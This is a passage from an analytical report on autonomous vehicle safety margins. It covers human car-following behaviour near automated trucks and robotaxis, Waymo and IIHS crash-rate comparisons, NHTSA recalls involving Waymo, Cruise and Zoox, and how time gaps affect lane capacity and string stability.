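A simulator study at the University of New South Wales seems at first to contradict the evidence of closer following. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 63 people in virtual-reality headsets each drove up to four times along a three-lane motorway, with automated trucks making up 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the other vehicles. As that share rose from 20 to 80 per cent, the time drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent of their total following time.

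The table separates the time that people spent behind cars from the time they spent behind trucks.

| Automated trucks in traffic | Following time spent behind a truck | Time gap below 1.5 s, overall | Below 1.5 s behind cars | Below 1.5 s behind trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.8% | 28.5% | 29.4% | 16.0% |
| 40% | 15.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% | 15.6% |
| 60% | 25.5% | 24.7% | 29.9% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 47.6% | 18.1% | 24.6% | 11.7% |

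At every level, people kept short gaps less often behind trucks than behind cars. As trucks became more common, people spent more of their time behind one, so the overall share of time at short gaps fell. At the 20 per cent level, people kept short gaps for 29.4 per cent of the time behind cars and 16.0 per cent behind trucks. If they had kept those habits at the 80 per cent level, where they would have spent 52.4 per cent of their following time behind cars and 47.6 per cent behind trucks, short gaps would have made up 0.524 × 29.4 + 0.476 × 16.0, or about 23 per cent, of that time.

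This accounts for slightly more than half of the fall. The rest comes from lower figures within each column at 80 per cent, but those changes were small enough to be chance. When the statistical model included the time spent behind trucks, the share of trucks in traffic had no significant effect of its own. Chen and colleagues conclude that the whole effect came from which vehicles people followed. The figures establish this for about half of the effect and provide no good evidence of adaptation in the rest.

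When a safety margin is estimated from data, reweighting old recordings can correct for a new mix of vehicles but not for new habits among human drivers.

Drivers closed up less often behind trucks than behind cars. They spent 39 per cent of their time behind trucks at a gap below 3 seconds, compared with 56 per cent of their time behind cars. Once they had closed up, they followed both at nearly the same distance, with a median time gap of about 1.6 seconds.

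The trucks' size may explain this better than their automation. Every truck in the simulator was automated, so the study cannot separate the two. Real-road studies have found that people follow light trucks and vans more closely than cars, the opposite of what happened in the simulator. If people also follow automated trucks more closely on real motorways, a larger share of these trucks would make short gaps more common.

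The spacing between the trucks may also affect how closely nearby drivers follow other vehicles. In a 2014 simulator study, Gouy and colleagues found that people shortened their headways while driving next to automated platoons with short internal gaps. The trucks in the New South Wales study aimed for 3-second headways within their platoons, so nearby drivers had no short gaps to imitate.

### What recordings and simulators can miss

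Jiao and colleagues argued in 2024 that shorter headways behind AVs might not reflect adaptation. As Rahmani and colleagues summarise the argument, it offers three alternative explanations, one of which is observation bias. An AV records only the traffic around itself, so the human drivers in the comparison group are also near an AV, and some may be in a queue behind it. The AV also measures the car directly behind it at close range, while two cars further away are harder to measure and may partly hide each other.

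Differences between drivers could also produce the result. A recording lasts at most 20 seconds and rarely shows the same person behind both an AV and a human driver. If impatient people overtake a slow AV and patient ones stay behind it, a comparison of followers partly reflects differences in patience. In the New South Wales study, stable differences between drivers accounted for 52 to 61 per cent of the variation in the main driving measures, while the experimental conditions accounted for 10 per cent at most. A modest imbalance between groups could therefore hide an effect of AVs or be mistaken for one.

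Jiao and colleagues' remaining explanation is that AVs and people drive differently. Without changing their habits, people can follow a car more closely when it holds a steady speed than when it speeds up and slows down.

The Waymo and Lyft data are also hard to compare because they were recorded in different places. Even when both drivers were human, the average PET in crossings was 0.6 seconds longer in the Lyft data. Some of the apparent difference between the companies' AVs may therefore come from the roads and drivers in Palo Alto, where the Lyft data was recorded.

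A simulator avoids several of these problems because the same person can drive in every condition, but people may not drive there as they do on the road. In the New South Wales study, drivers had 113 rear-end conflicts, defined as a TTC of 1.5 seconds or less, and the simulator logged contact between the vehicles in 44 per cent of them. That is about 50 contacts in roughly 2,800 kilometres, or one every 57 kilometres, a rate nobody could keep up for long on a real motorway.

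The average time gap also shrank with practice, by 0.13 seconds with each successive drive. The total reduction from the first drive to the fourth was about as large as the difference in gap between the lowest and highest shares of trucks. Chen and colleagues randomised the order of the drives and corrected for the effect of practice. Most of their participants were students, and 51 of the 63 were under 30.

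Previous research suggests that simulators reproduce following distance fairly well, but emergency responses less well. Chen and colleagues cite one comparison that found no significant difference between the headways people chose in a simulator and on the road, and another that found drivers braked less hard and responded more slowly in the simulator. Simulator results are therefore more reliable for differences between conditions than for exact times or distances.

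These studies all measure gaps and near misses instead of crashes, and a change in the average gap may not change the number of dangerous encounters. In the New South Wales study, short gaps became much less common but the rate of rear-end conflicts stayed the same. Most conflicts happened when a driver quickly approached a slower vehicle, typically about 200 metres after an on-ramp, so longer gaps during steady following did not prevent them. In the cut-in data, the typical gap was shorter ahead of AVs but very short gaps were rarer. Rahmani and colleagues' averages of 3 to 7 seconds are even further from a collision, and their data contain no crashes. They also smoothed the recorded speeds to remove fluctuations shorter than about two seconds, which would make any sudden braking look gentler in the data.

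### Who adapts, and in which direction

The average effects may be small because drivers adapt in opposite directions. In a field test by Zhao and colleagues, drivers who trusted AV technology followed a recognisable AV more closely, while sceptical drivers stayed further back. Neither group changed its distance when the AV was not recognisable. In research by Ma and Zhang, aggressive and moderate drivers became more aggressive around AVs, and aggressive drivers were the most likely to exploit them.

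The evidence suggests that people follow somewhat more closely behind cars they recognise as automated, mainly if they trust the technology. This effect appears in field tests, simulators and road recordings, which have different weaknesses. The evidence that people deliberately exploit AVs is weaker, and comes mostly from one staged experiment and from recordings with other plausible explanations. It is still unclear whether the AVs' caution causes either response, because drivers may be reacting to the sensors on the roof or to what they have heard about AVs.

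Even a modest shift creates a problem for an AV whose only safeguard is its margin. The AV can lengthen the gap ahead of it, but the driver behind sets the gap to the rear. The people who follow most closely are probably those who most trust the AV to drive smoothly, and they have the least room if it brakes hard to restore its own margin. (Rear-end crash counts are a matter for the next section.)

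The research also covers only brief contact with AVs. Participants in New South Wales spent about an hour in the laboratory, and those in Reddy and colleagues' study drove four scenarios of about ten minutes each. People who meet robotaxis every day have much longer to learn when the vehicles give way. Measuring what they learn would require following the same drivers for months as a local fleet grows.

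## What do crash and recall records show about caution?

Crashes are a more direct measure of danger than near misses. Waymo's driverless cars have now driven far enough to compare their crash record with that of human drivers, and the cars' record is much better. But the comparison reflects every difference between the cars and human drivers, not only the cars' caution. Recall filings and reports of individual crashes show more directly what caution did in particular cases, including some where it put people at risk.

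### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo publishes crash data for the miles its cars drive with nobody behind the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million of these miles (about 437 million kilometres) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares this data with a human benchmark based on police reports on passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.

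| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals depend on the number of crashes. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with the 1,024 the benchmark predicts, and 3 serious ones, compared with 58. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the benchmark.

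It is uncertain how many crashes human drivers fail to report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police, and Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The human rate also varies widely between cities, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86. Waymo's advantage therefore looks much larger in San Francisco (90 per cent) than in Phoenix (71 per cent), although its injury rate is slightly higher there.

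Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, with results for the first 56.7 million miles. In Waymo's summary of that paper, injury crashes fell by 92 per cent for pedestrians, 82 per cent for cyclists, 82 per cent for motorcyclists and 96 per cent at intersections. The latest figures, which cover nearly five times the distance, are 93, 86, 82 and 96 per cent respectively, so the early results were not just luck.

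The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers read the reports that AV companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes met that standard. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which covered about 50 million miles in the period.

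Smart Cities Dive reports resulting rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. Because Waymo had only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 60 and 76 per cent. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. If they had counted ten more borderline Waymo crashes, the reduction would be about 64 per cent. But many people do not report crashes that a reasonable person would, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage.

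The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. The San Francisco figure is far below Waymo's 90 per cent, but Waymo's figure covers only injury crashes, extends to 2026 and uses a different benchmark. IIHS found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes across the four cities combined, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

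### What the comparison does not cover

Waymo did not drive on freeways during the IIHS study period. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's own comparison also excludes freeways, because its cars have not yet driven enough miles on them. The comparison does not test winter driving either, since none of the five cities gets much snow. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because it has only annual averages for human traffic.

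An average can also hide a bad result in one condition, as it can when a margin is estimated from data. A crash rate for all of a city's streets would barely change if the cars handled floods badly but met only a few each year. The cars also have not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Waymo says that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Airbag crashes fell by the same 82 per cent as injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain little of the difference in injury crashes.

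The most important omission for judging caution is crashes between other vehicles. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched the Waymo car, because police records treat human-driven vehicles the same way. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out crashes in which a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits another car, even if the stop caused the crash.

### Why the record cannot isolate the margin

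A Waymo car keeps its distance, but it also never gets drunk, tired or distracted. It senses every direction at once, is designed to obey the speed limit, stays within an approved area and can request help from a remote worker when a scene is confusing. All of these can prevent crashes, and the crash totals combine their effects.

Newer safety equipment explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo's cars and human-driven ones. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, its cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models. Sobriety and attention are harder to rule out as explanations. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so there is no crash rate for them to compare with Waymo's.

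Rear-end crashes come closest to showing the effect of a safety margin. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. Long following distances could produce this pattern, because a Waymo controls the gap ahead but not the gap behind.

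The 91 per cent reduction may come more from quick braking than from long gaps. In Althoff and Lösch's motorway data, an AV's quicker response was enough to make nearly all the unsafe gaps safe.

A company could separate the two by running the same software on the same streets with two following distances, assigned to cars at random. At Waymo's current injury crash rate, each group would need to drive about 500 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent difference in that rate. Counting near misses would give an answer sooner, but only if they predict crashes equally well at both distances.

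### Crashes from behind

Most of the serious crashes that Waymo still has involve another driver's mistake. The Understanding AI article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, using Waymo's reports to NHTSA from 15 August 2025 to 16 March 2026. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time.

| What happened | Crashes |
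|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
| – at a stop sign or red light | 24 |
| – while the Waymo was moving | 13 |
| – while it yielded to a pedestrian or vehicle | 6 |
| – while it picked up or dropped off a passenger | 4 |
| – in a line of stopped cars | 1 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo from another direction | 12 |
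| Nothing touched the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

One of the four unclear cases was also a rear-end crash. A Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes when a dog entered the road, and the vehicle behind ran into the Waymo.

In Waymo's longer record, there were 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected over the same distance at the human benchmark rate. They made up 48 per cent of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes, compared with 17 per cent in the benchmark, because other types of crash were even further below the benchmark, by 96 per cent at intersections and 97 per cent for crashes involving a single vehicle. The high share is therefore poor evidence that cautious driving attracts rear-end crashes.

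It is less clear whether people run into Waymos less often than into each other. The benchmark of 169 includes both front and rear vehicles. If half were in front, human drivers would have been hit from behind about 85 times. Waymos were probably in front in nearly all of their 88 crashes, because they rarely hit the vehicle ahead. By this rough estimate, Waymos are hit from behind in injury crashes about as often as other cars. Teoh and colleagues' figure of 40 per cent fewer covers earlier years and includes crashes without injuries. Neither result suggests that cautious AVs are hit more often overall. Caution could still cause some crashes while other features prevent as many.

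The individual reports do not establish whether caution contributed to the crashes. In half of the 48 crashes, the Waymo had stopped at a sign or a red light, as any law-abiding driver would. Caution could more plausibly have contributed when the car was moving or yielding, but the journalist had to rely on Waymo's own descriptions, which may omit how hard the car braked or whether it needed to.

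Researchers would need exposure data, which show how often each kind of driver gets into the situation that precedes a crash. Suppose human drivers and AVs each cover 10 million miles. Human drivers yield 100,000 times, and another car hits them 5 times, or once in every 20,000 yields. AVs yield 200,000 times, and another car hits them 8 times, or once in every 25,000. An AV is then less likely to be hit each time it yields, but AVs have more crashes in total because they yield twice as often. Some of the extra yielding may also have saved a pedestrian, which a count of rear-end crashes would miss.

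A full comparison would therefore need the number of stops and yields, how hard each vehicle braked, how closely another vehicle was following, and what would have happened if the vehicle had not stopped or yielded. An AV company's sensors can record most of this for its own cars, but public records contain little of it for human drivers.

### Braking for no good reason

There is better evidence that one form of caution, sudden and unnecessary braking, can cause crashes. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after three rear-end collisions. In each, the Cruise car had a safety driver on board and had braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind.

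In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024), Cruise gave three possible reasons why its vehicles braked when followed closely. The software could wrongly predict where the follower was about to go, the sensors could become less precise at very short range, or the vehicle could react to a danger ahead that was not real. Braking is a poor response to someone approaching from behind because it shortens the gap the follower needs.

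Cruise said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. It had also reduced the problem by updating the software that detects other road users, predicts their movements and plans the car's path. NHTSA still asked for a recall, which covered all 1,194 cars in Cruise's US fleet. Unnecessary braking can be rare and still be a defect, because each case can endanger people in the vehicle behind.

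Waymo has had similar cases. Understanding AI describes one car that stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle nearby, though there may not have been one. Another began to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights for no stated reason. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind.

Sudden braking can also injure people without a collision, and crash counts leave those injuries out. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation that used data from the US workplace safety agency. Test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, suffered dozens of injuries in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that was not there. The data are incomplete and come from testing rather than public service, so they do not provide an injury rate for passengers.

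### A stop in a freeway lane

The clearest case of a cautious stop that endangered others happened near San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge on a rainy Saturday in October 2025. According to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101. The car could not continue, and there was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp.

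Over two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles joined the freeway and drove around it without incident. Then a Honda SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup swerved, broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet (about 4.5 metres) onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

The Waymo had left its operational design domain (ODD), so it stopped in a minimal risk condition, as a conservative policy requires. A human driver who had taken the same wrong turn would probably have continued to the next exit. Stopping kept the Waymo from driving in conditions it wasn't approved for, but everyone else had to get around it. Waymo's crash comparison excludes this case both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo.

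The danger from a stopped car also grows with the time it stays there. In March 2026, a passenger in Miami wrote on Reddit that roadworks had led a Waymo to the edge of its permitted area, where it braked abruptly and blocked a highway ramp diagonally. Several cars had to swerve around it during the 45 minutes before a tow truck removed it, though nobody crashed. (Stops that involve many vehicles at once are a matter for the section on fleets.)

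Understanding AI concludes that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In Palo Alto, for example, a Waymo stopped partway through a right turn to yield to a cyclist, who was crossing against a red light and rode into its side. The cyclist might have passed safely if the car had kept moving. The possible exception was in Santa Monica, where a Waymo hit a child near a primary school during the morning drop-off. It had braked from 17 to 6 mph, which Waymo says was faster than a person could have, but a more cautious car might have been driving more slowly to begin with.

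That conclusion applies to crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. The sample does not include cars that drove into danger without hurting anyone. Recall filings include such cases, and the cars in them were often not cautious enough.

### Slowing down is not always enough

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away but injured nobody.

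The sensors had therefore detected the hazard, and the software had responded cautiously by slowing the car. Driving slowly helps if a pedestrian steps out, but it does not make deep water safe to enter, so the car needed to stop or take another route. Waymo did not explain why the software slowed the car without stopping it. According to the filing, this fault occurs only on faster roads.

Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This reduced the operational design domain (ODD) without improving the cars' ability to assess water, so the restriction depends on Waymo predicting where floods will occur. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

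Zoox had a different problem with smoke, because its software did not recognise the danger in time. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox vehicle met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Firefighters had not yet placed traffic cones, and the vehicle drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it out, and the emergency crew then closed two of the three lanes with cones.

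A rule to stop when unsure did not help until the vehicle was already among the emergency crews. The software would probably have recognised cones, but an AV that needs them relies on other people to mark the hazard first. Zoox found no other event of this kind and no injuries. It recalled all 105 of its vehicles, had them avoid active fires as an interim measure, and released software on 15 July that better detects and responds to heavy smoke. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that, a week before the recall became public, the top US car safety official had told AV companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services.

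Caution about one hazard can also lead a car into another. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in April 2026 in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, the car may have kept a safe distance from one danger by entering a place where people could be working.

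Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events, then recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned roadworks and made it easier for remote workers to help. Of these changes, only the lower speed adds to a safety margin.

### To pull over or stay put

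The most serious case involved a car's response to a crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. In NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise states that its car steered right and braked hard but still hit her. The software then mistook the collision for a side impact. After stopping, the car tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres).

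Pulling over is usually the safer choice, and it would probably have prevented the crash on US 101 if there had been a shoulder. In this case, however, pulling over did harm because the software had misjudged where the woman was. A longer following distance would not have corrected that mistake, and it might not have prevented the first impact, since she came from the side.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed its investigation, suggests that Cruise's cars usually acted to avoid pedestrians. The 1,113 reported conflicts with pedestrians included five collisions, three of which caused injuries, and the car had acted to avoid all five. The reports don't cover every encounter, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate. But they suggest that a car can respond cautiously before a collision and still respond badly afterwards.

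Cruise changed its collision detection software so that the car would have stayed where it was. The company estimated that the old version could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have between one and ten such collisions, on average, over 100 million miles, a distance Waymo probably covered in the seven months of the Understanding AI review. Cruise had already paused its driverless service when it made the change, and it later closed down.

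Staying still after a collision can also be wrong. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph and stopped on it. It stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off, though his foot was not broken. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have learned from the Cruise crash to be more careful about moving after a collision.

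## What happens to traffic as more vehicles keep large gaps?

Waymo's crash record comes from streets where people still drive nearly all the other vehicles, and a few AVs with long gaps hardly affect the flow there. But a long gap takes up road that another vehicle could use, and the way a vehicle speeds up and brakes affects everyone behind it. As the share of AVs rises, these effects can cause queues and waves of braking, which are themselves dangerous.

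### How many vehicles fit through a lane

The capacity of a lane is the largest number of vehicles that can pass a point on it in an hour. Each vehicle takes up the point for its time gap plus the time it needs to cover its own length, so

vehicles per hour = 3,600 / (T + L/v)

where T is the average time gap in seconds, v is the speed, and L is the length of a vehicle plus the short space that drivers leave even when stationary.

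Suppose L is 7 metres and everyone travels at 25 metres per second, so L/v is 0.28 seconds. If all drivers keep a time gap of 1.4 seconds, each vehicle takes 1.68 seconds and the capacity is about 2,140 vehicles an hour. An AV with a gap of 2.5 seconds takes 2.78 seconds. If 30 per cent of the vehicles are these AVs, the average time per vehicle is 0.7 × 1.68 + 0.3 × 2.78, or 2.01 seconds, and the capacity falls to about 1,790 vehicles an hour.

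| Share of AVs | Average time per vehicle | Capacity per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.68 s | 2,140 |
| 10% | 1.79 s | 2,010 |
| 30% | 2.01 s | 1,790 |
| 50% | 2.23 s | 1,610 |
| 100% | 2.78 s | 1,290 |

The lost capacity matters only when the road is busy. If 1,500 vehicles arrive each hour, the lane can carry them even when half are AVs. If 2,000 arrive, a lane of human drivers can still carry them, but with 30 per cent AVs, about 210 more vehicles arrive each hour than can get through. After an hour, those 210 vehicles would fill about 1.5 kilometres of road if they stood still.

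This calculation assumes that human drivers don't change their gaps. If they followed AVs 0.15 seconds more closely than they follow each other, as one study of Waymo's recordings found, the capacity at 30 per cent would be about 1,820, which recovers less than a tenth of the loss.

A margin that depends on the weather can reduce capacity suddenly. The first worked RSS example required a gap of 40.5 metres at this speed, which would allow about 1,890 AVs an hour. Halving the braking the follower could rely on increased the gap to 100.1 metres, which would allow 840. If a shower made every AV in a city assume poor grip, a lane full of them would lose more than half its capacity within minutes.

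### Does a small disturbance grow or shrink?

The capacity formula describes traffic at a steady speed, but real traffic speeds up and slows down. Whether these changes grow or shrink along a line of vehicles depends on how each vehicle responds to the one ahead. The line is string stable if a small disturbance shrinks as it passes from one vehicle to the next. Suppose the first car slows by 1 metre per second and then recovers. If each follower slows by 90 per cent as much as the car ahead, the tenth follower slows by only 0.35 metres per second. If each slows by 110 per cent as much, the tenth follower slows by 2.6 metres per second, and in traffic moving at 25 metres per second the 34th follower has to stop, leaving drivers at the back in a jam with no visible cause.

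A common model of automated following sets the acceleration to

k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − T × own speed) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)

The first part corrects errors in the gap and the second responds to differences in speed. If the leader's speed rises and falls gently at frequency ω, the square of the follower's fluctuation divided by the square of the leader's is

(k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²)

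String stability requires this ratio to be 1 or less at every frequency. Slow fluctuations are the hardest to damp, and for them the requirement simplifies to

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

If the vehicle keeps a constant distance at all speeds, T is zero and the rule can never be string stable. A longer time gap always helps, but how long it must be depends on k₁ and k₂. With both at 0.2 and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the left side is 1.05, so disturbances grow. With a gap of 2.5 seconds, it is 2.25 and they shrink. For a more sluggish vehicle, with k₁ at 0.05 and k₂ at 0.1, the left side is only 0.8 at 2.5 seconds, so disturbances still grow. A vehicle that responds strongly to speed differences, with k₁ at 0.2 and k₂ at 0.6, is string stable at 1.5 seconds. Sensor delays make the requirement stricter.

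### Tests of commercial cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that keeps a set time gap while a human driver supervises. Researchers can buy cars with ACC and test them in long lines, which is difficult to do with AVs. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a leader that changed speed on a schedule, for example between 55 and 49 mph. The researchers fitted the model above, with a sensor delay, to each car's behaviour and found that all seven were string unstable.

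In a track test of this result, seven identical ACC cars followed a lead car. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, the slowdown grew by an average of about 23 per cent from each car to the next. It reached 25 mph by the end of the line, and the last car's ACC switched off. Four of the seven car models could not use ACC below 25 mph, so a growing wave could leave the driver to finish the braking just when the gap was shrinking fastest.

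In an earlier test of a 2015 luxury electric car, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that the fitted models were unstable at both the shortest and longest gaps a driver could select. Moderately long lines of these cars still damped some disturbances in simulation, which is possible because an unstable rule amplifies only some frequencies. With k₁ and k₂ at 0.2 and a gap of 1.5 seconds, fluctuations that take longer than about 14 seconds grow and faster ones shrink.

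These cars are now at least eight years old, and an AV may respond faster. But both tests show that a following rule can keep each car a reasonable distance from the one ahead and still cause problems for traffic further back.

### One car that smooths traffic

A single vehicle can also damp the stop-and-go waves that human drivers create. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track, with about 12 metres of road per car. They asked the drivers to behave as in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened. Waves appeared in every experiment, without junctions or lane changes to cause them.

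After at least 45 seconds of this, one car began to hold roughly the average speed of the traffic instead of accelerating into each gap and then braking. Its gap therefore grew when the cars ahead sped up and shrank when they slowed. The waves faded in all three experiments. Compared with traffic in a wave, fuel use fell by up to 40 per cent and the number of cars passing a point rose by up to 15 per cent. Hard braking also became less frequent, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), a review of this research. Software controlled the car's speed in two of the experiments and a trained human driver did in the other, so the benefit came from the style of driving rather than from automation itself.

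On the ring, a car with a generous gap increased the flow, whereas the capacity formula predicts a loss. Both can be right because traffic in a stop-and-go wave flows well below the lane's capacity, and the smoothing car recovers part of that shortfall. Unlike a vehicle that always keeps a 2.5-second gap, the smoothing car also lets its gap shrink when traffic ahead slows down. Stern and colleagues set a minimum and maximum gap, since a very short one is unsafe and a very long one slows everybody. On a road with several lanes, a long gap may also encourage other drivers to change lanes, which was impossible on the ring.

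The CIRCLES project tested the idea on a real motorway, Interstate 24 near Nashville, with 100 automated vehicles. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports one part of the test, in which a single vehicle drove differently in one of four lanes. A roadside system that tracks every vehicle on that stretch recorded smaller fluctuations in speed over time and smaller speed differences between vehicles. Because ordinary drivers could overtake or cut in, the test is better evidence of how they respond than a ring can provide. However, it is weaker evidence that the vehicle caused the smoother traffic, since new vehicles keep arriving on a motorway and a wave may fade by itself. The result also doesn't establish what 100 such vehicles achieve together, because it concerns only one.

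Estimates of how many smoothing vehicles a road needs are so far theoretical. Bahavarnia and Taha (2026), in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate the smallest share of AVs that keeps traffic on a single-lane ring string stable when human drivers differ from one another. In one simulation, removing about 62 per cent of the AVs left the traffic stable. But vehicles then strayed 28 per cent further from their steady positions, and a measure of how much model error the traffic could tolerate fell by 92 per cent. Traffic with the minimum number of AVs is therefore stable only if people drive almost exactly as the model predicts. The method also covers only small disturbances, so it gives no assurance about an emergency stop.

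### Why simulations disagree about the share of AVs

No public motorway has had 30 or 60 per cent AVs, so researchers simulate those shares. Their results range from large gains to large losses, largely because the simulations make different assumptions.

In *Behavior-rule dependence of capacity gains and hysteresis suppression*, Yagyu changed only the AVs' following rule. The road was a single-lane ring divided into cells 7.5 metres long, and human drivers slowed down at random half the time. The AV rules included ACC with a gap of 1.1 seconds and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for how a driver accelerates and brakes. The IDM used values that other researchers had fitted to human motorway driving. The table converts the highest flows to vehicles per hour.

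| AV following rule | Time gap | No AVs | 50% AVs | 100% AVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 1.1 s | 1,190 | 1,580 | 2,200 |
| IDM, human values | 1.6 s | 1,180 | 960 | 980 |
| IDM, twice the acceleration and braking | 1.6 s | 1,210 | 1,230 | 1,430 |
| IDM, shorter gap only | 0.8 s | 1,190 | 950 | 920 |
| IDM, both changes | 0.8 s | 1,200 | 1,210 | 1,620 |

Halving the gap made traffic slightly worse when the vehicles accelerated and braked gently, but better when they responded strongly. Cautious acceleration can therefore reduce road capacity as much as a large gap can. The capacity formula gives about 2,000 vehicles an hour for a gap of 1.6 seconds at the simulation's top speed, twice what the all-AV traffic achieved with the human values. Yagyu attributes part of the shortfall to the simulation's coarse cells, which exaggerate small changes in speed. The human baseline of about 1,190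 is also low compared with the 2,140 in the worked example, so it is easier for AVs to improve on.

Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, found a much smaller capacity gain of about 7.5 per cent when AVs trained by trial and error replaced all the human drivers. In the worked example, cutting the average gap from 1.4 to 1.28 seconds would have the same effect. The result was sensitive to the AVs' target time gaps. Kumar and colleagues also warn that earlier studies predicted large gains because they assumed instant reactions and very short gaps.

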